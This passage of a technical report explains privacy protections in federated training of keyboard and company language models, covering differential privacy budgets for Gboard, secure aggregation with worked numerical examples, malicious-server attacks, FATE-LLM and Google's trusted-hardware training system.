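The tree is itself a factorisation, in which C has one row for each block. Engineers can have a computer search for the factorisation that gives the least error instead of choosing one by hand. *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (McMahan, Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports a production comparison in which changing only the noise, from the tree to an optimised factorisation, reduced ρ from 0.52 to 0.24.

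That optimised method requires engineers to estimate the number of rounds and the gaps between a phone's contributions before training starts, and its protection weakens if they guess wrong. It also stores hundreds of model-sized sets of noise. McMahan and colleagues developed a version that tolerates wrong guesses and stores about four sets. For an Indonesian model trained for 2,350 rounds, it achieved ε = 3.93, compared with 9.29 for the tree method, with slightly better accuracy.

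### Limiting how often one phone takes part

DP-FTRL does not require knowing which phones will take part, but it does require limits on how often each one does. In the four-round tree, ρ grows with a total found by counting a phone's contributions to each block, squaring each count and adding the squares. A phone that takes part only in round 1 contributes once to each of three blocks, for a total of 3. If it takes part in rounds 1 and 2, it contributes once each to "1" and "2" and twice each to "1–2" and "1–4", for a total of 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10. If it takes part in rounds 1 and 4, only "1–4" receives two contributions, and the total is 8.

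Kairouz and colleagues overstated some of their privacy guarantees in the first published version of their paper because they overlooked that one user could contribute to the same block more than once. They corrected the proof in 2021, before Google announced its first Gboard model trained with the method.

The calculation therefore uses two numbers. Maximum participations is the most rounds any phone takes part in, and minimum separation is the fewest rounds between two contributions from the same phone. Google enforces them indirectly with a timer on each phone, which might block the phone from contributing again for 24 or 144 hours. Daly and colleagues point out that engineers know the exact numbers only after the run, because the speed of training varies.

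The separation between a phone's contributions cannot exceed the number of users divided by the number of phones per round. With one million users and 6,500 phones per round, it is at most about 153 rounds, so some phones might have to take part 20 times in a run of 3,000 rounds. Spain's 4.2 million users allow up to 647 rounds. In Google's first run there, the separation was 313 rounds with a 24-hour timer, and in a later run it was 526 with a 144-hour timer. Largely because of this change, ρ fell from 0.81 to 0.35.

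Using more phones per round reduces the separation between one phone's contributions but allows more noise. Xu and colleagues compared runs with 500 phones and a noise multiplier of 0.54 with runs using 6,500 phones and a multiplier of 7. The noise in the average was about the same, and the models were as good or slightly better with more phones. But each phone was much better hidden, since the privacy loss from a contribution falls with the square of the noise multiplier. For populations of reasonable size, this gain outweighs the loss of separation.

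Shorter training on users' phones also limits what a model reveals. Google first trains each model on C4, a public collection of web text, which saves about 1,000 rounds of training on phones. The DP guarantee covers what people type into Gboard, but not personal information in C4. Google Research's *Synthetic and federated* describes a later experiment that replaced C4 with synthetic text from a large language model. Next-word accuracy after this first stage was 22.8% higher in relative terms, but the models still needed private training on user data before launch.

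### Gboard's privacy budgets up to 2024

In February 2022, Google announced the first Gboard model with a formal differential privacy (DP) guarantee, for Spanish in Spain. It had 1.3 million parameters and trained for six days. By 2023, every neural next-word model in Gboard had a DP guarantee, and Google required one for any neural language model it launched in the keyboard from then on.

| Model | Reported | Estimated users | Phones per round, at least | Rounds | ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ |
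|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, Spain | 2022 | 4.2 million | 6,500 | 2,000 | 8.9 |
| Portuguese, Portugal | 2023 | 0.83 million | 6,500 | 530 | 13.69 |
| Spanish, Spain | 2023 | 4.2 million | 6,500 | 1,900 | 5.37 |
| English, US | 2023 | 13 million | 6,500 | 1,360 | 4.49 |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 2024 | 16.6 million | 12,000 | 2,000 | 0.994 |

In February 2024, Xu and Zhang reported in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* that more than 30 Gboard models had ε guarantees between 0.994 and 13.69. They described an ε of 10 as reasonable for machine learning and an ε of 1 as strong, though these thresholds are conventions and don't follow from the mathematics. To reach 0.994 for Brazil, Google used matrix factorisation, almost doubled the number of phones per round and limited each phone to two contributions in 14 days. A Spanish model for Latin America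 reached the same ε by combining users from several countries. Google's newer system, which trains inside protected hardware, has since reached smaller ε values.

In live tests, Xu and colleagues found that models trained with DP performed about as well as the neural models they replaced, which were trained without it. Users picked the new US English model's suggestions 0.39% less often, but its accuracy rose by 0.11%. The Brazilian model improved slightly on both measures. However, these are large markets, and Google used such results to help decide when to stop training and which models to launch.

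### Who gets weaker protection

People who use less common languages get weaker guarantees. Portugal has too few Gboard users to keep a phone's contributions far apart, so the separation was only 54 rounds and some phones could take part eight times. The resulting ε of 13.69 allows one person's data to make a result about 880,000 times more likely. A later run for Portugal lowered ε to 8.19 with better noise and fewer rounds, which was still eight times the Brazilian figure.

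The guarantee protects each phone, not each person. This is stronger than user-level DP for a shared phone, because the guarantee covers everyone who uses it. It is weaker for someone who types on two phones. If both take part in training, the limit on ρ for that person is four times as high, because it grows with the square of the number of phones. The limit grows in the same way for a secret that several people type on their own phones, such as a family's alarm code.

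Each published guarantee also covers only one training run. Google trains separate models to predict the next word and to re-rank candidate words, and it replaces them over time. A phone in Spain could have contributed to the 2022 next-word model (ρ = 0.81), its 2023 successor (0.35) and the 2023 re-ranking model (0.89). The combined privacy loss is up to ρ = 2.05, or an ε of about 15.8 by the standard formula. McMahan and Thakurta compared the 0.81 favourably with the 2.63 that the US Census Bureau chose for the 2020 census, but the combined 2.05 is much closer to the Census figure.

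Google also doesn't count every use of the data. Xu and colleagues exclude the trial runs used to choose settings, which they call modest, and the choice of the final version from test results. Using a finished model for something else doesn't weaken the guarantee, because no calculation on the model alone can reveal more about its training data than the model already does. Smart compose reuses the next-word model, so it has the same guarantee.

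### Whether the real leakage is smaller

Xu and Zhang argue that models trained with DP may be more private than their worst-case guarantees imply, citing research on privacy audits. In an audit, researchers plant data such as the canaries in Carlini and colleagues' experiments and measure how well an attacker can detect it.

Pillutla and colleagues describe the protection that Gaussian noise gives as a guessing game. An observer sees one number drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and must decide whether the distribution's mean is 0 or μ, where μ = √(2ρ). Telling whether a particular user took part in training is at least as hard as winning this game. For the first Spanish model, μ is about 1.27, so an observer who starts with even odds can be right at most 74% of the time. The model's ε of 8.9, taken alone, would allow more than 99.9%. Both limits are correct, but the 7,300-fold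 change in the odds that ε allows could occur only in extremely rare runs. The same calculation gives 83% for the Portuguese model with ε = 13.69 and 53%, close to chance, for a Brazilian model with ρ = 0.014.

These figures assume an observer who sees every noisy update and knows all the data except A's. A keyboard user has only the finished model, so the leakage to that person is probably smaller. The guarantee also covers Google's authorised engineers, who can see the model after every round, and participants who compare two consecutive versions of the model, as in the attack by Shrikanth and colleagues.

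Audits are weaker evidence than DP's mathematical guarantee because they test only the attacks researchers try, and a better attack might succeed. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that DP also limits attacks nobody has invented yet. Xu and Zhang also give no audit results for the models they launched. Their claim is plausible if the attacker has only the released model, but it doesn't justify treating an ε of 13.69 as if it were 1.

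### What the server still sees

All these guarantees depend on Google's server adding the noise correctly. Google has published the central code, but *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) lists verifying the server's DP guarantees as an open challenge. The server also receives the updates before it adds the noise, although in other designs each phone adds some noise. Only two of the more than twenty models that Xu and colleagues describe, one for US English and one for Spanish in Spain, also used secure aggregation.

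## Secure aggregation: hiding each participant's update from the server

Secure aggregation uses cryptography to let a server compute the sum of many updates without seeing any individual update. Gboard's version builds on a design by Google researchers Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, published in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2017).

### Masks that cancel

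Suppose phones A, B and C have updates of 4, 7 and 2. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. A and B choose 5, A and C choose 9, and B and C choose 3. In each pair, the phone that comes first in the alphabet adds the mask to its update and the other phone subtracts it.

| Phone | Update | Masks | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +5 +9 | 18 |
| B | 7 | −5 +3 | 5 |
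| C | 2 | −9 −3 | −10 |
| Sum | 13 | 0 | 13 |

The server adds 18, 5 and −10 and gets 13, the true sum. It can't recover the individual updates, because many combinations of updates and masks produce the same messages. For example, updates of 1, 6 and 6 with masks of 8, 9 and 7 would also have produced 18, 5 and −10.

If B tells the server its update and its masks, the server can subtract 7 and learn that A's and C's updates add up to 6, but it can't work out either one. Bonawitz and colleagues prove that an honest-but-curious server learns only the sum of the other phones' updates, even if some phones share everything they know with it, as long as the number of those phones stays below a set threshold.

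### Agreeing on masks through the server

Phones usually can't connect to each other directly, so all their messages pass through the server. They use Diffie–Hellman key agreement, a method for agreeing on a secret over a channel that others can read. In a toy version, everyone knows the numbers 5 and 23:

1. A picks a secret number, 3. It calculates 5³ = 125, divides by 23 and publishes the remainder, 10.
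2. B picks a secret number, 15, and publishes the remainder of 5¹⁵, which is 19.
3. A raises B's 19 to the power of 3, and B raises A's 10 to the power of 15. Both get a remainder of 5, which is their mask.

The server sees 10 and 19. With numbers this small, it could try every possible secret, but real systems use numbers so large that this is infeasible.

A model with millions of parameters needs a mask for each one. The two phones generate these masks by using their shared number as the seed for a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a short seed into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so the phones don't have to agree on millions of separate numbers. This limits how much extra data each phone sends. For about 1,000 phones and a million parameters, Bonawitz and colleagues calculate that each phone sends 1.73 times as much data as it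 would without protection.

### Phones that drop out

Suppose B loses its connection after agreeing on masks but before sending its message. The server has 18 and −10, which add up to 8, although the updates of A and C add up to 6. The extra 2 comes from the masks they share with B, which no longer cancel.

If the server asked A and C for those masks, one of them might disconnect before answering, leaving even more masks to remove. The protocol therefore prepares for dropouts with secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces so that a minimum number of pieces recovers it and fewer reveal nothing.

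In the example, B's secret number is 15. B draws a straight line with a height of 15 at position 0 and a random slope, say 6. It gives A the height at position 1, which is 21, and C the height at position 2, which is 27. Two points determine the line, so A and C together can recover the 15, but A's point alone is consistent with any secret. Real systems calculate with remainders and use a more complicated curve, so that the threshold, the number of pieces needed, can be higher than two. The server passes these pieces between phones in encrypted form. If B disappears, the server asks the remaining phones for their pieces, recovers B's secret number and recalculates all of B's masks.

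This creates a new danger if B was only slow. B's message of 5 might arrive after the server has recovered B's masks, and the server could then calculate B's update as 5 + 5 − 3 = 7. Bonawitz and colleagues prevent this with a second mask that each phone chooses for itself. If B's own mask is 8, it sends 13 instead of 5. Removing the shared masks from the late message now gives 15, and the server can't tell how much of that is the update.

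B also splits its own mask into pieces for the other phones. At the end of the round, the server requests pieces of the secret number for each phone that dropped out, and pieces of the phone's own mask for each phone whose message arrived. An honest phone never hands over both kinds for the same phone. A malicious server might try to get both by telling some phones that B dropped out and others that it didn't. To prevent this, a stronger version of the protocol has the phones sign the list of phones still taking part and check each other's signatures before handing over any pieces.

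Dropouts force the server to do a lot of extra computation, which *LightSecAgg* (2021) describes as the main drawback of this approach. If 650 of 6,500 phones drop out, the server has to recalculate the masks that each of them shared with the 5,850 remaining phones. That is 3.8 million masks, each with as many numbers as the model has parameters. *LightSecAgg* instead arranges the pieces so that the server can recover the total of all the masks at once. Google adopted a later version of the original approach, in which each phone shares masks with only a small group of others. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* credits this version with large reductions in communication and computation.

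### Whole numbers that wrap around

Masks as small as those in the example leak information about the updates. If the server knows that no mask exceeds 10, it can infer from A's message of 18 that A's update is at least −2. To prevent this, phones use modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. If the numbers wrap at 32, C's −10 becomes 22. The server adds 18, 5 and 22 to get 45, which wraps to 13. When every mask from 0 to 31 is equally likely, every possible message is equally likely too, whatever the update was.

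Real updates are fractions and can be negative, so phones first convert them to non-negative whole numbers. The clipped updates in the averaging example were +0.3, −0.2 and +0.3. Each phone multiplies its update by 100 and adds 30, which gives 60, 10 and 60. The server receives their sum, 130, subtracts the three 30s and divides by 100 to get the correct +0.4. The numbers must wrap at 181 or higher, because three values of up to 60 could add up to 180.

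Most updates aren't whole numbers after scaling, so phones round them up or down at random. A value of 25.37 becomes 26 with 37% probability and 25 otherwise, which makes the result correct on average. But rounding can push an update slightly above the clip norm, the maximum size on which the DP guarantee depends. Xu and colleagues therefore have phones repeat the rounding if the result is too large, and they use a slightly higher clip norm in the privacy calculation.

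A larger scaling factor makes rounding more precise but produces larger numbers to send. For a model with 2.4 million parameters, a clip norm of 5 and 6,500 phones, the formulas of Xu and colleagues give these results:

| Scaling factor | Increase in the clip norm | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.2% | 21 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 24 |

An ordinary number in a model update takes 32 bits, so neither choice adds much to the data a phone sends. To keep the numbers this small, each phone also applies a random rotation to its update, which spreads any unusually large value across all the parameters. The server reverses the rotation after adding up the updates.

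### Letting phones add part of the noise

With DP-FTRL, the server adds the noise, so it still sees the exact sum. In distributed differential privacy, each phone adds a small amount of noise to its update before masking it, so the server receives only a noisy sum.

The variances of independent noise add up, so if a round of 6,500 phones needs a total noise variance of 1, each phone can add noise with a variance of 1/6,500. That is far too little to hide a single update, but secure aggregation ensures that the server sees only the total. Without it, every phone would have to add noise with the full variance of 1, and the standard deviation of the noise in the sum would be about 81 times as large.

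Because masking works with whole numbers, the noise must also be whole numbers. Google researchers have proposed suitable distributions, including the Skellam distribution. When phones each add Skellam noise, the total noise also follows a Skellam distribution. Each phone must add slightly more noise than it would if no phones dropped out, because the total won't include noise from those that do.

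Distributed noise is hard to combine with DP-FTRL. DP-FTRL needs much less noise because the server later subtracts noise that it added in earlier rounds, but the phones in one round don't have access to the noise that other phones added in the round before.

### Where Gboard has used secure aggregation

The keystroke-correction model, Gboard's first with secure aggregation, launched to English users. The white paper reports that the model matched the quality of a version trained without secure aggregation. Google also used secure aggregation to train a model that triggers automatic word correction, but the white paper mentions a launch only for the keystroke model.

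For US English and for Spanish in Spain, Xu and colleagues report next-word training runs with and without secure aggregation.

| Model | Secure aggregation | Rounds | Most contributions per phone | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, US | no | 2,800 | 7 | 1.31 |
| English, US | yes | 1,360 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Spanish, Spain | no | 1,900 | 3 | 0.35 |
| Spanish, Spain | yes | 1,750 | 4 | 0.52 |

The US English model has a much stronger privacy guarantee than its predecessor because its training run was shorter and made phones wait 144 hours between contributions instead of 48, not because of secure aggregation. In Spain, the model trained with secure aggregation has a slightly weaker guarantee than the one trained without it. In live tests, the quality of both models was about the same as without secure aggregation. But training was notably slower, and the protocol is harder to run with the large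 rounds that a strong DP guarantee requires.

Google's descriptions differ on whether phones added noise to their updates for these models. The white paper describes the US English model as trained with "DP-FTRL + SecAgg/DDP", where DDP stands for distributed differential privacy. Xu and colleagues write that the server added the noise and that they did not consider noise added on phones. Their account is more detailed and includes the algorithm, so it is probably correct. If so, the server saw the exact sum of each round's updates.

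For Gboard's other federated models, Google relied on operational controls. According to the white paper, the service combines updates in an isolated system as soon as they arrive. Access lists restrict who can reach that system, and sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. Reviewers check code changes and confirm that each total includes a minimum number of updates.

### What a sum still reveals

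Secure aggregation hides who contributed what, but not information that is identifying in itself. If one phone in a round trains on an unusual surname, the bias for that word may rise in the sum. Bonawitz and colleagues point out that the server then learns that at least one person in the round typed the word, but not who. This is harmless for a common word, but a surname or a rare combination of words may be enough to identify someone.

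Secure aggregation protects participants much less when there are few of them. With two participants, each can subtract its own update from the sum to get the other's. With three, any two can work together to expose the third's. Even a larger group gives limited protection if its members can extract data from the average, as Shrikanth and colleagues did when they recovered whole sentences.

Secure aggregation also makes some attacks harder to notice, because the server can't check individual updates for poisoning.

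### A server that breaks the rules

The guarantee in Google's white paper assumes an honest-but-curious server, a correct key exchange and enough honest phones. Two attacks that don't break the cryptography show how much the guarantee depends on the server's honesty.

Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2022), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, exploit the fact that a phone can't see which model the other phones received. The server sends A the normal model and sends B and C a manipulated one whose updates are always zero. One way to do this uses a common type of artificial neuron that outputs zero for any negative input. If the server makes the input to such a neuron strongly negative for all data, training can't change the neuron's parameters. B and C then send only their masks:

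- A sends 4 + 5 + 9 = 18.
- B sends 0 − 5 + 3 = −2.
- C sends 0 − 9 − 3 = −12.

The sum is 4, which is A's update. Pasquini and colleagues also propose making each phone's masks depend on the model it received. The masks then cancel only between phones that have the same model, so a server that sends out different models gets a meaningless total.

*Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack in which the server fills the round with fake clients, then subtracts their updates from the sum to isolate the update from the one real phone. Having every phone use the same model doesn't prevent this, because the attacker controls all the other clients.

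Distributed noise is a weak defence here because fake phones don't have to add any. If 6,500 phones share the noise for Google's usual noise multiplier of 7, each phone's share has a standard deviation of about 0.087 times the clip norm. If A is the only real phone, that share is all the noise in the sum, and A's privacy loss in that round is ρ ≈ 66 instead of about 0.01 in an honest round. A ρ of 66 offers practically no protection. Google's white paper says that distributed DP adds protection "even against a malicious server", but this holds only if enough of the other phones are real.

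### Google's replies, and Willow

Bonawitz and colleagues anticipated fake clients. Their stronger protocol, which they prove secure against a malicious server, requires each phone to register its identity in a public directory and sign its messages, so that other phones can check that they are dealing with registered participants. The protection therefore depends on the directory, which someone other than the server has to run and which must not accept invented phones.

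The token that Gboard's phones present is meant to protect the service against botnets. The other phones never check it, so it doesn't protect users against fake phones that Google might create. Stronger proof of identity would conflict with Google's aim of keeping the phones anonymous.

These attacks arguably matter less for Gboard because Google also writes the keyboard app and could change it to read what people type, without manipulating the training. But researchers can inspect an app, whereas a server that sends one user a special model might leave no visible trace. The attacks also matter if someone else gains control of the server.

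As a longer-term answer, the white paper proposes running the aggregation as open-source software inside protected hardware, so outsiders could check that the server follows the protocol.

Google researchers have also continued to develop the cryptography. *Willow: Secure Aggregation with One-Shot Clients* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol in which phones don't have to wait for each other. Each phone sends a single message and can then disconnect. A separate committee of participants holds the key for decrypting the total.

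A simplified version with the same three updates works like this:

1. A, B and C choose their own masks, 20, 11 and 30, and send the server 24, 18 and 32.
2. Each phone also sends its mask, encrypted so that only the committee can decrypt it. The server can add up encrypted masks without decrypting them.
3. The committee decrypts the total of the masks, 61.
4. The server subtracts 61 from 74, the sum of the masked updates, and gets 13.

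In the actual protocol, each phone encrypts a short key instead of a full-length mask, and the sum of the keys decrypts the sum of the updates. The committee's work therefore doesn't grow with the size of the model.

Willow handles dropouts among the phones that contribute data, but it relies on the committee. If the server controls enough committee members, it can decrypt individual updates. Unless something else limits who can take part, the server can also fill a round with fake clients, so that even an honest committee decrypts a total containing only one real person's update.

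### How FATE hides updates between companies

FATE uses secure aggregation in horizontal training, with a coordinator called the arbiter acting as the server. According to Liu and colleagues, the goal is for the server to learn the combined parameters but no individual participant's data.

According to *Homogeneous Neural Networks*, in FATE's documentation for older versions, each company adds random numbers to its model before sending it, and all the companies' random numbers add up to zero. The companies get the seeds for these numbers from a Diffie–Hellman exchange, according to FATE's *Homo Framework*, last updated in December 2021. These numbers are essentially the pairwise masks described above. The documentation describes no procedure for dropouts, but dropouts are a smaller problem between companies whose servers run continuously.

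FATE's *Federated Logistic Regression* describes another option for horizontal logistic regression, in which some participants calculate with an encrypted model that they can't read. This mode uses Paillier encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers. A later method called BatchCrypt made Paillier encryption much faster for horizontal training.

FATE's *Homo NN* lists federated averaging with secure aggregation as a feature of neural network training in the current generation of the software. Secure aggregation appears to be on by default. The example code in FATE's *Homo-NN Tutorial* doesn't request it, but the log of the run, from December 2023, shows both participants and the coordinator using it.

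Secure aggregation can achieve little in a small federation like the tutorial's, which has only two participants, with 227 and 228 training records. Each receives the average of the two models, weighted about equally, so either can subtract its own contribution and calculate the other's model exactly. The example also gives the coordinator and one of the participants the same party number, as if one company played both roles. The tutorial runs locally on public data, so it exposes no private data, but a real project with this layout would get almost no protection from the masks. The older documentation required at least two hosts in addition to the guest, or three participants in total, "for model security reasons".

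FATE's secure aggregation doesn't add differential privacy. The documentation for its current neural network training lists secure aggregation but not clipping, noise or a privacy budget. So by default, FATE hides updates from the coordinator but doesn't limit what the trained model can memorise.

### FATE-LLM

*FATE-LLM* (Fan, Kang and colleagues, 2023) describes FATE's module for large language models, released in April 2023. Companies usually start from the same public model and train only a small addition to it. One method, LoRA, leaves the model's large tables of parameters unchanged and trains two much smaller tables for each, whose product it adds to the large one. For ChatGLM-6B, a Chinese-English model with about six billion parameters, LoRA reduced what each company had to train and send to 0.058% of the total.

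The companies send these additions to a server for secure aggregation, and the server returns the average. FATE-LLM has versions of this process for companies with models of different sizes, and for cases where the server's owner has a larger model and doesn't want to share it.

Fan and colleagues tested FATE-LLM on writing advertising text, with two simulated companies that each had 57,000 examples. Federated training brought little benefit. On ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a text shares with a reference text, the LoRA model scored 32.3 after federated training and 31.8 when each company trained alone. On ROUGE-2, which compares pairs of words, the federated model scored slightly lower than either company's own model. With only two participants, each could again have calculated the other's contribution.

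Fan and colleagues write that differential privacy "can be applied" during training, but report no experiment with it and no ε. Their list of privacy and security features also includes FedIPR, which embeds hidden watermarks in a model so that companies can prove ownership, but doesn't protect training data.

According to FederatedAI's *Release v2.2.0*, a later version of the software can use differential privacy to protect step-by-step explanations that a remote large model generates to train a company's smaller local model. This protects text that passes between the company and the remote model, not the updates that companies average.

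The missing noise matters because secure aggregation doesn't change the finished model. Experiments in *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training* extracted training data from jointly trained language models using simple text generation. Larger models leaked more, and an attacker who tracked the model's changes from round to round could extract even more. In a federation of companies, every participant can track those changes.

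Adding DP to FATE-LLM would not be simple. Hiding everything one company contributes, as Gboard does for each phone, takes so much noise that it would drown out the updates of three companies, as it did those of three phones in the averaging example. A more practical goal is to protect each customer's record by having every company limit the effect of any single record and add noise during its own training. This needs much less noise, but it doesn't hide general facts about a company's business.

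LoRA also makes secure aggregation harder because it represents each update as the product of two small tables. Suppose one company's tables contain just the numbers 2 and 3, and another's contain 4 and 1. The products are 6 and 4, which average 5. But averaging the tables separately gives 3 and 2, whose product is 6. Ordinary secure aggregation can only add, so it can't average the products unless the companies first multiply out their tables, which makes the messages far larger. *SecLoRA* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an encryption method that combines the products exactly without a trusted third party.

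The same multiplication also complicates adding noise. According to *Differentially Private Federated Low Rank Adaptation Beyond Fixed-Matrix*, adding noise to both tables amplifies the noise in the model, while keeping one table fixed makes the model learn less well.

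## Trusted hardware: training on Gboard data in servers that outsiders can check

Gboard's privacy guarantees up to 2024 depend on servers adding the right noise and then discarding each phone's update, which nobody outside Google could check. In September 2026, Daly and colleagues described a replacement that Google already uses in production. Phones encrypt their training data and upload it, and Google's servers train the model inside trusted execution environments (TEEs). Only programs that Google has published can decrypt the data, and those programs add the noise.

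A TEE is an isolated area of a processor designed to stop the machine's operator from reading or altering its contents. Google's system uses AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, which each protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others). Normally the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, can read everything inside them. With SEV-SNP or TDX, the processor encrypts a virtual machine's data before it leaves the chip and stops the hypervisor from reading the unencrypted data.

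This would achieve little if Google could put any program inside the TEE. Remote attestation lets outsiders find out which program is there. The hardware calculates a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character, and signs it with a key that the chip maker has certified. An outsider can compile the published source code and compare its hash with the signed one.

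Google first used this approach in Gboard for a simpler task, finding new words that many people type. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* describes that system, whose source code is public.

### One upload, from phone to model

Suppose A's phone takes part in training a next-word model.

1. While it is charging and on Wi-Fi, the phone prepares the training examples that the task needs.
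2. It requests an encryption key from the key management service, a cluster of TEEs that holds the keys for all uploads. The phone checks that a public log lists the software this service runs.
3. It also checks that the log contains the access policy, which names the only programs that may ever process the data.
4. The phone encrypts its examples, ties them to the policy and uploads them. Its work is now over.
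5. Once enough phones have uploaded, Google starts the training program in a TEE called the root. The key service compares the root's attestation with the policy and hands over the decryption key only if they match.
6. The root checks the attestations of other TEEs, called workers, and divides the computation among them. Google's experiments needed as few as 14 machines. In each round, the TEEs calculate the updates for 6,500 uploads, add them up, and add noise that partly cancels out over later rounds.
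7. At intervals the root releases the noisy model to Google's engineers.

The policy contains the full Python training program, so anyone who reads the policy can find the privacy budget in the code. In the example that Daly and colleagues print, one line sets the maximum ρ at 0.58, and the program stops with an error if the calculated ρ is higher. The policy also lists hashes for the firmware, kernel, operating system and container in which the program runs, and it sets a minimum security version for AMD's firmware.

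The design also prevents the fake-phone attack on distributed noise, because the program adds all the noise itself. A's guarantee holds even if every other upload in the round is fake.

### Stopping the server from repeating a round

*Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2025) describes a weakness in noise that cancels between rounds. In a simple version of the method, each round adds fresh noise and subtracts half of the previous round's fresh noise. Suppose the true sum in round 1 is 4 and the noise is +6, so the server sees 10. The server then fills round 2 with fake phones that contribute zeros. The result of round 2 is new fresh noise minus 3, and the server can learn very little from that result alone.

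But a server that can restart the TEE from the state it saved after round 1 can run round 2 a thousand times. Averaging the results cancels the fresh noise and leaves −3. The server can then calculate that the noise in round 1 was 6 and the true sum was 4.

Restoring an old state like this is a rollback attack, and running several copies from the same state is a forking attack. Attestation doesn't prevent either. A restarted TEE has to load its saved state from the operator's storage, and the operator can supply a genuine but outdated copy.

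Google has the key service keep the record. Its TEEs agree on every change, and the root can release a result only if the key service updates the record at the same moment. Daly and colleagues give the example of a program that saves encrypted recovery information after every round and releases a model every ten rounds. If it crashes in round 206, its replacement may resume from the information saved after any of rounds 200 to 205. It can't go back further, because it would release the model for round 200 a second time with different noise.

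Takagi and Hasegawa of the Japanese company LY Corporation propose that phones do this job. In their design, phones still calculate updates, and the TEE only combines them and adds noise. In each round, a random group of phones checks the TEE's proof that its state is current, and the round cannot finish without their approval. A malicious server may control some phones, but it can't choose which phones check the proof, so a forged proof has perhaps a one in 100 million chance of passing.

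They criticise systems in which a group of TEEs keeps the record, as Google's key service does. Such systems have a lot of trusted code, which makes mistakes more likely, and some lose their state if most of the TEEs crash together. The point about complexity is fair, but auditing needs phones to be online in every round, a dependence that Google built its new system largely to escape. Client auditing is also a research prototype, whereas Google's system has trained models for Gboard.

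### More phones and less noise

| Model and measure | Earlier system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese: phones whose data trained the model | 8.5 million | 17.8 million |
| English, 5,000 rounds: most contributions from one phone | 8 | 3 |
| English, 5,000 rounds: fewest rounds between contributions | 561 | 1,822 |
| English, 5,000 rounds: noise multiplier needed for ρ = 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |
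| English, live test: ρ | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| English, live test: training time | 2 months | 3 weeks |

For the Japanese model, the 17.8 million uploads arrived in about six days, and each model trained for 3,000 rounds. A phone now needs only one brief connection, and most of the available phones that did not upload in time had no suitable data. The program used all the uploads evenly, so phones that are often online no longer have more influence on the model. People who rarely charge their phones on Wi-Fi may still be missing from the training data.

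For the English model, the privacy gain comes from using each phone's data fewer times and spacing the repeats further apart. Training for 5,000 rounds with 6,500 phones in each takes 32.5 million contributions. Google had 11.8 million uploads, so it used each one 2.75 times on average and never more than three times. Because the data was already on the server, the program could space the repeats as far apart as possible. The earlier system had to use phones when they were available. It blocked each one for six days after a contribution, which at about 100 rounds a day let some phones take part eight times. To match the new system's ρ of 0.232, the earlier system would have needed almost twice as much noise.

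The required noise jumps when a run has so many rounds that some upload must be used one more time, so the best place to stop is just before that point.

In the live test, Google compared models on 3.5 million phones per arm. The best model from the new system had a ρ of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the English model then in production, even after Google recalculated the older model's budget with the newer noise method. By the standard formula, these values correspond to an ε of about 4.7 and 8.3 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Typing speed and the rate at which people changed Gboard's suggestions stayed about the same.

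The live test showed gains in privacy and training time but not in accuracy, although the paper's summary also claims better accuracy. Google tried only one training configuration for each model, so there is room for improvement. The measurements are Google's own, and outsiders can check the privacy budget in the published program but not the typing results.

The Brazilian model of 2024, trained on the earlier system with more phones in each round, reached a ρ of 0.014, a stronger guarantee than 0.215. The new system can also do little for small languages. Even if every Gboard user in Portugal uploaded data, rounds of 6,500 phones would keep each phone's contributions at most 127 rounds apart.

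### Limits that Google acknowledges

Google has so far used the system for models of up to 10 million parameters. In the earlier system, phones limited model size, and in 2024 Daly and colleagues put the practical ceiling at 10 to 20 million parameters. The limits are now on the server, where much larger models would probably need graphics processors inside the TEEs and faster communication between the root and its workers.

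The operator can also see which encrypted uploads the program uses in each round, though not what they contain. Because the selection is visible, the program can't use the reduction in noise that random selection would otherwise allow in DP-SGD. To hide the selection, Daly and colleagues suggest shuffling the uploads verifiably, or fetching more of them than the program needs and choosing among them in secret.

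When the public program starts, it can load settings and even a routine that transforms each user's data. Google supplies these and doesn't have to publish them. The differential privacy guarantee can still hold, because the program can apply the routine to each user's data separately and then limit that user's contribution. Daly and colleagues mention the risk that a hostile routine could still leak data by a route other than the released model.

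The key service enforces data expiry only on a "best-effort" basis. The expiry date also limits how long training can run. If keys last 30 days and the program starts six days after the first upload, it has 24 days to produce results.

### Who has to be trusted now

A phone checks that the access policy is in the public log, but not whether the program in the policy keeps messages private. Google could publish a program that released every message in plain text, and phones would accept it. The protection is that somebody would notice, because Google would have had to publish the evidence in the log first.

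That requires people to watch the log, compile the software, compare the hashes and read the training program closely enough to find a mistake in its privacy accounting, like the one Kairouz and colleagues made in their first proof. Google's researchers wrote in 2024 that policies must stay simple enough to convince outside readers. In their 2026 paper, they invite external auditors but name none who have examined the system.

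The phone's own checks are part of the software that Google installs, so a changed app could skip them. Researchers can reverse-engineer an app, though, which they could never do with Google's servers.

The system still relies on AMD and Intel to make chips that keep memory secret and to certify only genuine hardware. Recent research gives reasons to doubt that the chips keep memory secret.

### Watching how a program uses memory

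A TEE hides the contents of memory better than it hides which parts of memory a program uses. The hypervisor can track which 4-kilobyte pages a virtual machine uses, and by observing the processor's cache it can narrow this down to 64-byte blocks. Leaks of this kind are called side channels.

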